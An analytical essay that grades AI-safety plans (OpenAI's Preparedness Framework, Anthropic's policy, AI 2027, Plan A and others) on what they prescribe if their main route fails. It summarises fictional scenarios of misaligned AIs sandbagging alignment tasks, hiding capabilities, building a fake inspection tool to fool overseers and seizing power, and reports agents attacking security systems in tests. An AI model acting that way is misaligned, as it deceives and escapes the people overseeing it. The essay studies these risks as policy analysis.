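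They don't say what OpenAI would do if no such organisation existed by then. They also don't make work on the automated researcher conditional on one existing, although they expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years. March 2028 was 21 months away when they wrote this. Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the IAEA came into existence 43 months later, in July 1957. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal before anybody had the power to slow it down.

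Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* notes that Anthropic had said something similar the week before, and likens the two appeals to a warning that somebody needs to take control soon. If OpenAI believes this, it should have a plan for the period when nobody has taken control. The June plan gets a grade of "none" because it states the need for coordination but gives no instructions for what to do if coordination fails.

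OpenAI's later proposals only partly fill the gap. In September, the company called for international technical standards but said they would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Such standards could help governments agree on when a model is dangerous, but they wouldn't give anyone the authority to slow its developer down.

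OpenAI is better prepared for Congress failing to act. Its chief global affairs officer writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety rules. Until Congress does, OpenAI will support state laws and work with other developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support". This is a complete fallback for a small failure, as the American chip factories are in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But OpenAI's fallback is unlikely to slow any developer down. The four Californian bills it endorsed the same day cover independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of gene-synthesis orders.

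### The rule for Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage before release.

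| Area | A model is Critical if it can do either of these |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, produce a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Do AI research better than human scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

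OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight.

OpenAI's commitment to halt until it has adequate safeguards earns a grade of "full" because the halt, like the pause Anthropic once promised, would never end if adequate safeguards were impossible. It is OpenAI's best answer to the failure of its main route, and it doesn't need another company or a government to act first.

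The Framework's main weakness is that it bases a halt on a model's capabilities rather than on evidence that alignment has failed. If OpenAI found a model deceiving its evaluators or sabotaging safeguards, the Framework would require safeguards that still worked despite this, but only if the model had reached High or Critical capability. OpenAI could learn that its alignment methods didn't work and still have no rule requiring it to stop until a model became capable enough.

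The Framework is also in tension with the June plan. An automated researcher better than human scientists would count as Critical, and the Framework warns that OpenAI's current oversight practices would be insufficient at that level. So if OpenAI achieves its main research goal, it may have to halt until it has better safeguards. This could be a sensible place to stop, but OpenAI would need those safeguards before it has the automated researcher, which is partly meant to help develop them.

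### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that OpenAI's precautions prevent less of the harm once a rival has made the world more dangerous. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

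These conditions are fairly strict and would stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. But they tie its standards to those of the least careful developer. If a rival released a Critical model with almost no protection, OpenAI could meet the last condition with only slightly better safeguards.

The condition about overall risk is also less reassuring than it sounds. Five companies could each correctly judge that they add little to the danger their rivals have already created, yet together add a lot.

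Although the clause does not specifically address halts, it could let one end sooner, because a lower standard for safeguards would be easier to meet. When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. OpenAI's earlier policy was not to release anything above "medium" risk.

### What happened when a model reached Critical

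OpenAI first had to apply the rule to Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls and paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

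OpenAI therefore approved the model's release 25 days after suspecting it was Critical, without stopping all work on it. This is arguably consistent with the Framework, since OpenAI specified stricter controls in the same announcement that disclosed its suspicion. Still, the rule worked as a safeguard here, delaying parts of the main route and making them safer before OpenAI continued.

The standard for Critical safeguards was also unfinished when OpenAI needed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, found that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical thresholds. OpenAI had said in the Framework that it expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it still needed an approach beyond the current Framework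 and "will evolve" the policy. But when OpenAI announced two weeks later that Astra was Critical, its link to the Framework still led to the April 2025 update. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published a revised version since.

According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. The dispute matters because a halt rule depends on how well people measure whether a model has crossed its threshold.

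### Safety cases as a condition for continuing

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The paper says this would ideally be a full safety case, like those already used in aviation and nuclear power.

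The Framework lets OpenAI continue until a model reaches a threshold. The new proposal would make an important improvement by requiring OpenAI to have a positive argument that continuing is safe, even if nobody has found a dangerous capability. Anthropic set itself a similar burden of proof in 2023.

OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation. In the meantime, some documentation short of a safety case would have to suffice. OpenAI described its guidelines as initial and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. It would presumably have to stop a run that lacked the documents, but it has not yet settled how good the documents must be.

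By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. It also said it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's safety standards. A review that can delay a finished product is a serious safeguard, but to make it a fallback, OpenAI would have to decide what to do if model after model failed the review for the same reason.

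### Never building it

At the end of November, OpenAI wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over the future. It proposed limits on how smart AI can become relative to people, which developers could relax as safety techniques improved. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

This differs sharply from 2023, when OpenAI's leaders dismissed stopping in a single paragraph. The new position is still incomplete, as is Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. OpenAI has said what it would do, but not what evidence would show that building superintelligence meant surrendering control.

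The thresholds might eventually supply that evidence. OpenAI wants to base them mainly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is one divided by the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. With a number like this, everyone could know in advance where they have to stop and show their safeguards.

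But perplexity has serious problems as a shared limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. NDTV Profit reported that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

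### Correcting mistakes along the way

OpenAI's best defence of these gaps is that nobody can plan for superintelligence in such detail. The company relies on iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly capable systems, watching what goes wrong with each and fixing it before releasing the next. Altman gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI worried about releasing. The worry turned out to be misplaced, and a detailed emergency plan based on it would have been wrong too. He adds that iterative deployment isn't OpenAI's only safety strategy.

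There is decent evidence that the method works on the mistakes it catches. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a new model after several incidents and turning the failures into tests. Improving on these tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built another test to see whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests and that Astra never did.

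A company relying only on a 2018 plan would probably not have thought of that test. But iterative deployment is still a safeguard, because each correction is meant to let OpenAI continue more safely. It also assumes that mistakes are small enough to survive. In the Framework, OpenAI tracks capabilities whose harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and if such a harm went far enough, nobody could improve the next version. OpenAI's leaders accepted this in 2023, when they wrote that the possibility of existential risk meant "we can't just be reactive".

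Somebody also has to be able to make the corrections. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argues that competition will push companies to take people out of the loop once they no longer contribute, even if alignment succeeds. OpenAI might then notice that it had handed too much authority to AI and find that taking it back would mean losing to a rival that didn't do the same.

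Finally, corrections take time. In August 2026, OpenAI needed more than three weeks to strengthen Astra's safeguards enough that it was willing to release the model. In the Framework's example of Critical self-improvement, a new generation of models arrives in four weeks. At that speed, a correction that took as long as Astra's would leave OpenAI only a few days to discover what had gone wrong with one generation before the next was ready.

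## AI 2027: the race and slowdown endings as contingency planning

OpenAI relies on finding the problems in one model before it releases the next. *AI 2027* is a story about a company that finds a serious problem with its best model, and ten people who must vote on whether to keep using it. The story has two endings, one for each possible result of the vote.

### The evidence against Agent-4

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has automated most of its own research. It runs 300,000 copies of its newest model, Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain wants its models to follow the Spec, a document that lists their goals and rules. But Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and could reliably reward honesty only where somebody could check the answers. Agent-4 ends up wanting to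 succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats the Spec as an annoying constraint. It intends to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

The researchers can't see any of this directly. They have three pieces of evidence:

- When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been using some of its ability to do these tasks badly on purpose.
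- Probes that measure a model's internal activity suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work has nothing to do with either.
- Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming if it were there.

The evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned is inconclusive, because the probes give false alarms and the experiments show only that misalignment would be hard to detect. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the previous model, Agent-3, design a more transparent replacement. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they consider the evidence circumstantial, and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind.

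In October, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already nervous, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Their opponents reply that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government attacked DeepCent's data centres or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring for Agent-4, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

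The committee votes 6–4. AI 2027 doesn't specify who votes which way, but the result would have been reversed if two members of the majority had switched.

In AI 2027, the American government had already made contingency plans in August, and its plans for losing the race were much better than its plans for losing control of AI. If America's lead shrank, the government could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. The Pentagon would also plan strikes on Chinese data centres. A much smaller group considered what to do about a rogue AI. Nobody was sure what such a plan would look like, but officials and OpenBrain agreed to have an emergency system for shutting down any data centre where someone detected anything suspicious.

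This agreement is nearly a full fallback, with a very low threshold and a clear action. Yet a month later the researchers find plenty that is suspicious, and nobody shuts anything down. AI 2027 doesn't explain why. Two plausible reasons are that a shutdown would have ended America's lead and that the agreement didn't make any particular person responsible for ordering one.

### If the committee votes to continue

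In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, which knows what evidence would make the committee stop and keeps that evidence from appearing. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for inspecting AI systems, which passes every test but always reports that a model's thoughts are harmless.

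By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees. December is probably the last month when people could have regained control.

Over the next two years, Agent-5 and DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned, push their countries into an arms race and then arrange a peace treaty. Both countries replace their AI systems with Consensus-1, a successor designed by the two models. It is supposed to help everyone flourish but serves the two models instead. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

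OpenBrain's quick fixes are safeguards that do harm, because they remove the evidence of the problem without removing the problem. The safety team keeps writing urgent memos but has less and less evidence to support them. The committee also sets no condition for changing its mind. By November its members are reassured because they decided that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. They could have approved Agent-4 for four weeks and then required a second vote, with outside researchers reporting to them in the meantime. This would have been a small concession for the six members who wanted to continue, and it might have saved everyone's lives.

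### If it votes to slow down

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* begins with a partial measure and gets stricter as the evidence improves:

1. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share. They now have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read and check for lies.
2. Several dozen outside alignment researchers join the project, which gives it five times as much expertise. They put the same questions to isolated copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, and the copies contradict each other. It turns out that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI system's internal workings, but hid this so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and restarts older models.
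3. The enlarged team builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. The researchers avoid training its reasoning to look nice, so that it doesn't learn to hide bad intentions. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without somebody reading about it. It speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.
4. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times as much as DeepCent has.
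5. Hundreds of researchers try out training methods on Safer-1 and read its reasoning to see which ones work. By January 2028, they have an aligned model, Safer-2, which helps to build the next.
6. In July 2028, DeepCent's model secretly contacts the American superintelligence, Safer-4. It admits that it is misaligned and offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space. The two systems design a treaty, and both governments accept it.

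In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", the committee's vote delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028. In February, the President gets three options from Safer-3: do nothing, race to defeat China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. In April, some people beg for more time. The alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, nobody will find out until it is too late, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

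Both endings also include a treaty under which the United States and China replace their chips and install a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. To an ordinary citizen in 2028 or 2029, the two endings would look much the same, with inspectors in the data centres and the threat of war receding. In one ending, everyone survives because a few hundred researchers found a good training method the previous winter.

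Even the good ending leaves enormous power with the Oversight Committee, which by then has ten to twenty members. Its members might hand control to Congress and eventually to the public, or keep it forever. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both plausible.

### What the slowdown needs

The slowdown ending depends on a series of lucky events, and losing any of them would change it a good deal.

| What the slowdown needs | In the story | Without it |
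|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misalignment | Tests and probes expose Agent-4's sabotage | There is nothing to vote on, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 |
| A timely leak | The memo appears within about a month | OpenBrain's leaders probably decide alone, and they want stronger evidence |
| A narrow vote | Six of ten choose to slow down | The race ending |
| A lead to spend | OpenBrain is two months ahead | DeepCent pulls ahead while OpenBrain retrains |
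| Cooperative rivals | Other American companies give up their chips without suing | OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's computing power instead of five times |
| Tractable alignment | Researchers find a working method in about three months | OpenBrain is left with a weaker, misaligned model and no safe way to improve it |
| Peace | China considers war but doesn't start one | The two countries fight before they can make a deal |

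The first condition is doubtful, because Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming. Catching it might not be enough, since Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and would be well placed to learn of the committee's decision before anyone locked its memory.

OpenBrain's lead is gone by December, when the two companies' models are about equally capable, and it moves ahead again only because it has far more chips. AI Futures Project wrote a variant in early 2026, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), because several real companies seemed to be competing for first place. In that version, two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. In the original story, OpenBrain spends all of October training a model less capable than the one it had in September, which would use up a one-month lead. The President could use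 the Defense Production Act to deal with American rivals, but would have to act quickly.

Alignment is the most important condition, because the others only give researchers more time to achieve it. The scenario allows a few months for a problem that MIRI thinks could take decades, although AI systems do most of the work. If the researchers had tried everything by January and Safer-1 was still misaligned, the committee could keep using a model whose reasoning it can read, stop, or hope that the next model turned out better. AI 2027 doesn't say which it would choose, because Safer-2 works, but anyone planning to follow this route needs to know.

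### Does an ending count as a fallback?

The slowdown ending has all three parts of a fallback: evidence that the leading model is misaligned, a return to weaker and more transparent models, and a committee that orders the return. It would be one of the most detailed published fallbacks if a government adopted it as policy.

A fallback is something a plan prescribes, but *AI 2027* is a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the slowdown ending their best guess at how people could muddle through with luck, hard work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They write that it "does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for", and that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They think slowing down is a better choice than racing when the characters vote on it, but they reject many of the decisions that follow and don't recommend a course of action after the vote.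 *AI 2027* therefore gets a grade of "none". This isn't a criticism, because it was never presented as a plan.

Kokotajlo and colleagues believe that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, are aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and invite them to sketch their own version in ten pages. The request is reasonable, because while Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both assign decisions to named people, neither describes which older model the company would return to if its best one seemed to be scheming. A real company could also choose and vet its outside researchers in advance, whereas OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, has to find several dozen during a national scandal.

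### Plan A

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China fail to reach an agreement whenever people negotiate, so their AI systems have to reach one for them. The group's later recommendation requires people to reach an agreement years before anybody has built a superintelligence.

In Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without a deal between the American and Chinese governments, it would arrive in 2030. A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo as the authors.

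In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 says that the two governments begin by declaring their computing power and pausing new training runs. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains how they would then make cheating difficult. Only a few companies can design or manufacture AI chips, so inspectors could make sure that new ones went only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in huge data centres, and sales records would help trace the rest. The two countries would move all these chips to sites that both could audit, with monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

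Training would resume once the system worked. Frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, so nobody could get far ahead in secret. The two governments would set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it in both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s, they would stop raising it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. Millions or billions of these systems would work on alignment inside sealed data centres, watched by people and by AI systems from other companies and countries. Around 2040, if everyone was very confident that the systems were aligned, governments would give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would come after that.

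MIRI would stop well before this point. Plan A deliberately builds systems that could be dangerous and relies on keeping them contained while they solve the problem. In return, it offers voters and companies much more than a halt does, including cures for diseases and an economy that roughly doubles every year.

*Introducing Plan A* predicts that the deal will weaken with age, so the plan also moves fairly quickly. The paper gives the example of American and Russian nuclear arms control, which held for a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine strained it and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until somebody could train a dangerous model on a few scattered computers. The hidden 1.5% of chips are a third reason to hurry. If computing power were all that mattered, work that took a country's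 full supply one month would take the hidden chips more than five years. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a secret project would need over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

So the parties have a decade or two to solve alignment. If they fail, they will have to rely on either an agreement that gets weaker every year or AI systems they don't yet trust.

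### If the deal breaks

If a country breaks the deal, Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can disable the other's AI chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes one arrangement, in which the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia. The chips there would work only while they kept receiving encrypted messages from China telling them to continue. If China caught the United States cheating, it could presumably stop sending the messages. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that the purpose is to ensure no country can safely use a large cluster of chips for a sudden bid for superintelligence.

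This is a full fallback, because it specifies a failure (one side breaks the deal), an action (disabling that side's chips) and who takes it (the other side). It is also better than MIRI's rule on withdrawal, which depends on a state that wants to race first giving up its chips, because under Plan A the rival can disable them from the beginning.

The threat to shut down the other country's chips would be hardest to believe when it mattered most. Rodriguez and Cox report in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s in this scenario, and everyone receives a dividend pegged to the value of computing power. If China shut down America's chips, it would have to expect America to retaliate, and both countries would lose most of their economies in an afternoon. A Chinese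 leader might accept that to stop a superintelligence, but surely not over a few hundred missing chips. Either country could therefore cheat a little at a time. Smaller penalties, such as shutting down one data centre for each violation, would make the threat more believable.

Forethought also worries about what happens if the switch doesn't work. During the slowdown, the world keeps making chips that it isn't allowed to use for training the most powerful systems. If the deal collapses, that "dry tinder" could feed a much faster intelligence explosion than if there had been no deal. This matters a great deal to somebody who puts the risk of the ordinary race killing everyone at 10% and expects a shortage of computing power to keep progress gradual, but hardly at all to somebody who puts that risk at 99%.

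Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 10% without a deal, 2% if a deal holds and 40% if it breaks. The deal then reduces the risk only if its chance of breaking is below about one in five. Forethought acknowledges that Plan A takes this problem into account, and that this is why the power to destroy chips is so central to the plan.

*Introducing Plan A* also says that people would prepare to trade with AI systems that break out of the sealed data centres, instead of treating them purely as enemies. This is a rare attempt to plan for a loss of control, but it is incomplete because it doesn't say who would negotiate.

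### If nobody makes a deal

The scenario includes four alternatives to Plan A. According to SmarterX, candidates in the story's 2028 presidential election converge on competing plans. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* lists them all.

| Plan | What the United States does | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| B | Leads a coalition against China and sabotages its AI projects | The sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* |
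| C | Spends some of its lead on safety | The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* |
| D | Races | The race ending of *AI 2027* |
| S | Seeks an indefinite halt | MIRI's agreement |

The candidates treat Plans B, C and D as rival policies to choose from at the start, though the plans look like a sequence of fallbacks, since each needs less cooperation than the one before. If China rejects Plan A, the United States can still form a coalition with its allies, and if they refuse too, a leading company can at least slow down a little. A president who had tried Plan A would want to know how long to negotiate before giving up, and whether Plan B was the best next step, since sabotaging China would make it much harder to go back to Plan A. The list is only a partial answer to failed negotiations, because it includes different actions and a government to take them, but no failure condition that would move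 the government from one plan to another.

The legal publication Lawfare, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A. An estimate this uncertain is a good reason to choose the next plan before negotiations start.

### Objections to Plan A

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The United States and China might both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Friedman thinks the plan avoids this problem by giving China much of what it would want.

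*Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that it assumes America makes good decisions, though it tries to have every other country behave realistically. It argues that China would agree to an enforced tie because China shares America's fears and is losing the race, so a tie would improve its position. This explains China's motives reasonably well but makes America's harder to understand, because America would have to give up its lead. The scenario assumes a wise president who does so.

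A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement doubted that politicians would get that far. The reader thought a government frightened of AI companies would be more likely to take them over, using the Defense Production Act if necessary, because that is a simpler election promise. Something close to this happens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. A takeover wouldn't rule out a deal with China, and might even make one easier to enforce, but it would give the president a great deal of power.

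Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, accepts the plan's inspections and kill switches but calls it "only half of a deal" because it has no procedures for making decisions, such as when to raise the capability ceiling. If America wanted to raise it and China didn't, the two might argue for months without either breaking the agreement. Destroying chips would be absurd because nobody would have cheated, but the plan would have stopped working. MIRI's draft does have a council and voting rules for such disputes, though the council can deadlock too.

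The AI Futures Project gives a secret project that breaks the deal less than a 10% chance of victory in the scenario, because it would have to make rapid progress without anyone noticing, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader replied that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down, but China would have to slow down too, since almost all its chips would be under inspection. The more serious worry is that a country can have good reasons to sign without intending to comply, so nobody should treat its signature as evidence that it has no secret project.

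The estimate would also be wrong if somebody discovered a way to build superintelligence with far fewer chips. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one commenter asks about a secret project that uses a more brain-like design. The reply is that such sudden breakthroughs seem rare, and would be more of a concern if Plan A greatly increased the effort to find them. Plan A might do so, because a vast number of AI systems as capable as the best human scientists would spend years doing research. Companies would also publish their algorithms, and if one of them published a method that needed far fewer chips, every secret project could use it.

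## The provisions side by side, and the plans without a fallback

A plan's main route can fail because nobody takes it, or because people take it and it breaks down later. Under Plan A, the United States could disable China's chips if China broke the deal, but a president who couldn't get a deal in the first place would have only a list of rival policies to choose from. *Superintelligence Strategy* and OpenAI's later policies also handle one failure better than the other, so every plan gets two grades, one for each failure.

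Anthropic and OpenAI already follow their own plans, so for them "never adopted" means that the rivals and governments they rely on don't join in. OpenAI has two rows because its later policies differ so much from its 2023 statement. Plan A has a row because it is a recommendation, which *AI 2027* is not.

| Plan | Main route | Failure condition | Prescribed action | Actor | Preparation needed | If that fails too | Never adopted | Breaks down |
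|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Verified halt led by the US and China | A covert project that enforcement can't stop | Left open | National leaders | Chip tracking, an Off Switch | Nothing stated | Partial | Partial |
| *A Narrow Path* | National bans, then a treaty | None stated | None | Nobody | None stated | Nothing stated | None | None |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Deterrence by threat of sabotage | A rival races anyway | Sabotage, in rising steps | Rival states | Spies, cyberweapons, red lines | Missile strikes or war, with no rule for choosing them | None | Full |
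| Anthropic | Build frontier models and learn to make them safe | Alignment looks unsolvable, on unspecified evidence | Sound the alarm, perhaps stop | Anthropic | Evidence that convinces outsiders | Nothing stated | Partial | Partial |
| OpenAI, 2023 statement | Coordinated development under an international authority | None stated | None | Nobody | None stated | Nothing stated | None | None |
| OpenAI, later policies | The same, with AI helping to do alignment research | A Critical model without adequate safeguards | Halt its development | OpenAI | Good capability tests, a finished safeguard standard | Nothing stated | Partial | Full |
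| *AI 2027* | None, as it is a forecast | In the story, signs that the best model is misaligned | Return to weaker models | Oversight Committee | Outside researchers, usable older models | Not described | None | None |
| Plan A | Verified US–China slowdown | One side breaks the deal | Disable its chips | The other side | Switches built into the deal | Trade with escaped AI systems, in one scenario | Partial | Full |

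No plan has a full fallback in case it is never adopted. Non-adoption is the more urgent failure because it is the current situation. There is no halt agreement, no 20-year ban and no international body that could slow the companies down.

All three full grades are for actions that one party can take alone. A state can sabotage a data centre, and OpenAI can stop working on its own model, without anyone else's consent. It is much harder to say who should act when a treaty is never formed, because the plan gave most of the jobs to the treaty's members.

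### How firm the grades are

MIRI's draft agreement has a detailed procedure for violations, but that counts as enforcement, not a fallback. It gets "partial" for a breakdown because of one sentence, in which leaders weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of building superintelligence themselves. It gets "partial" for non-adoption only because MIRI's separate research agenda includes the question of what officials and developers should do in a world without a halt. The agreement alone would get "none". A looser reading could raise the breakdown rating to "full", since Article XII lets a state act when the Executive Council is deadlocked, and the agreement would arguably have broken down if the United States and China were bombing each other's data centres under that article.

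*A Narrow Path* includes measures for companies that break its rules but none for countries that never pass them. ControlAI's response to a reluctant parliament is more campaigning, which is already its plan. On the most favourable reading, the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model would count as a fallback, since it has a trigger, an action and somebody responsible. That would raise the second grade to "full" for a single escaped or misbehaving model, but the grade for the collapse of the ban itself would still be "none".

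The full grade for *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on treating a threat and its execution as different actions. A strict reader could object that a state which threatens sabotage and then carries it out has followed a single strategy. Sabotage would then count as enforcement rather than a fallback, and the grade would drop to "none". The distinction seems worth keeping, because deterrence is supposed to work without an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't cover non-adoption, in which governments never build the cyberweapons or never agree on red lines, because Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers already live under MAIM.

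Anthropic's 2023 essay states an aim for the worst case but gives no procedure for reaching it. Its later scaling policy names the people who decide, but makes most of the promised delays depend on what competitors do. If rivals are careless and close behind, Anthropic may continue, but must publish a comparison of its risks with theirs. Non-adoption gets "partial" because the policy identifies a failure and an actor, though the action is mostly to continue. A reader who thinks permission to continue can't be part of a fallback would grade it "none". The breakdown grade would be "full" if Amodei, who has said Anthropic would stop, had also described the evidence that would convince him. The company's original promise to pause was graded "full".

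OpenAI's 2023 statement has no fallback on any reasonable reading, since it rules out stopping and offers no alternative. The company's later policies are better. They let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, which rates the same weak "partial" as Anthropic's clause. Their rule for Critical models rates "full", although it responds to a model's abilities and not to a failure of alignment. A strict reader would therefore call it a safeguard, which is how it worked with Astra.

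*AI 2027* describes a fallback but does not prescribe it. If a government adopted the slowdown ending as policy, the breakdown grade would rise to "full". Plan A gets "partial" for non-adoption because it lists other policies without saying when to switch to one. Its kill switches get "full", but a reader who thinks they enforce a deal that is still in effect would grade them "none".

The provisional readings mostly hold, and the grades for a breakdown are the most open to argument. Sabotage, shutdowns and kill switches can all be read as enforcement if the plan is still in effect afterwards, or as a fallback if it is not. The grades for non-adoption are firmer because there is less text to interpret.

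### An outside assessment of the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on how responsibly they develop and release their systems. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth and newest edition in July. Its staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June, and seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, used them to assign letter grades.

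There are 37 indicators in six domains. Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well and decides how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains. It uses the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 2.66 points (a C+), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

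The relevant domain is existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds humans. It is the industry's weakest of the six domains. Anthropic and OpenAI each get a D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six companies fail. Part of the grade depends on whether a company has a credible strategy, including clear criteria for halting development and a protocol for serious signs of misalignment, which together are close to a fallback.

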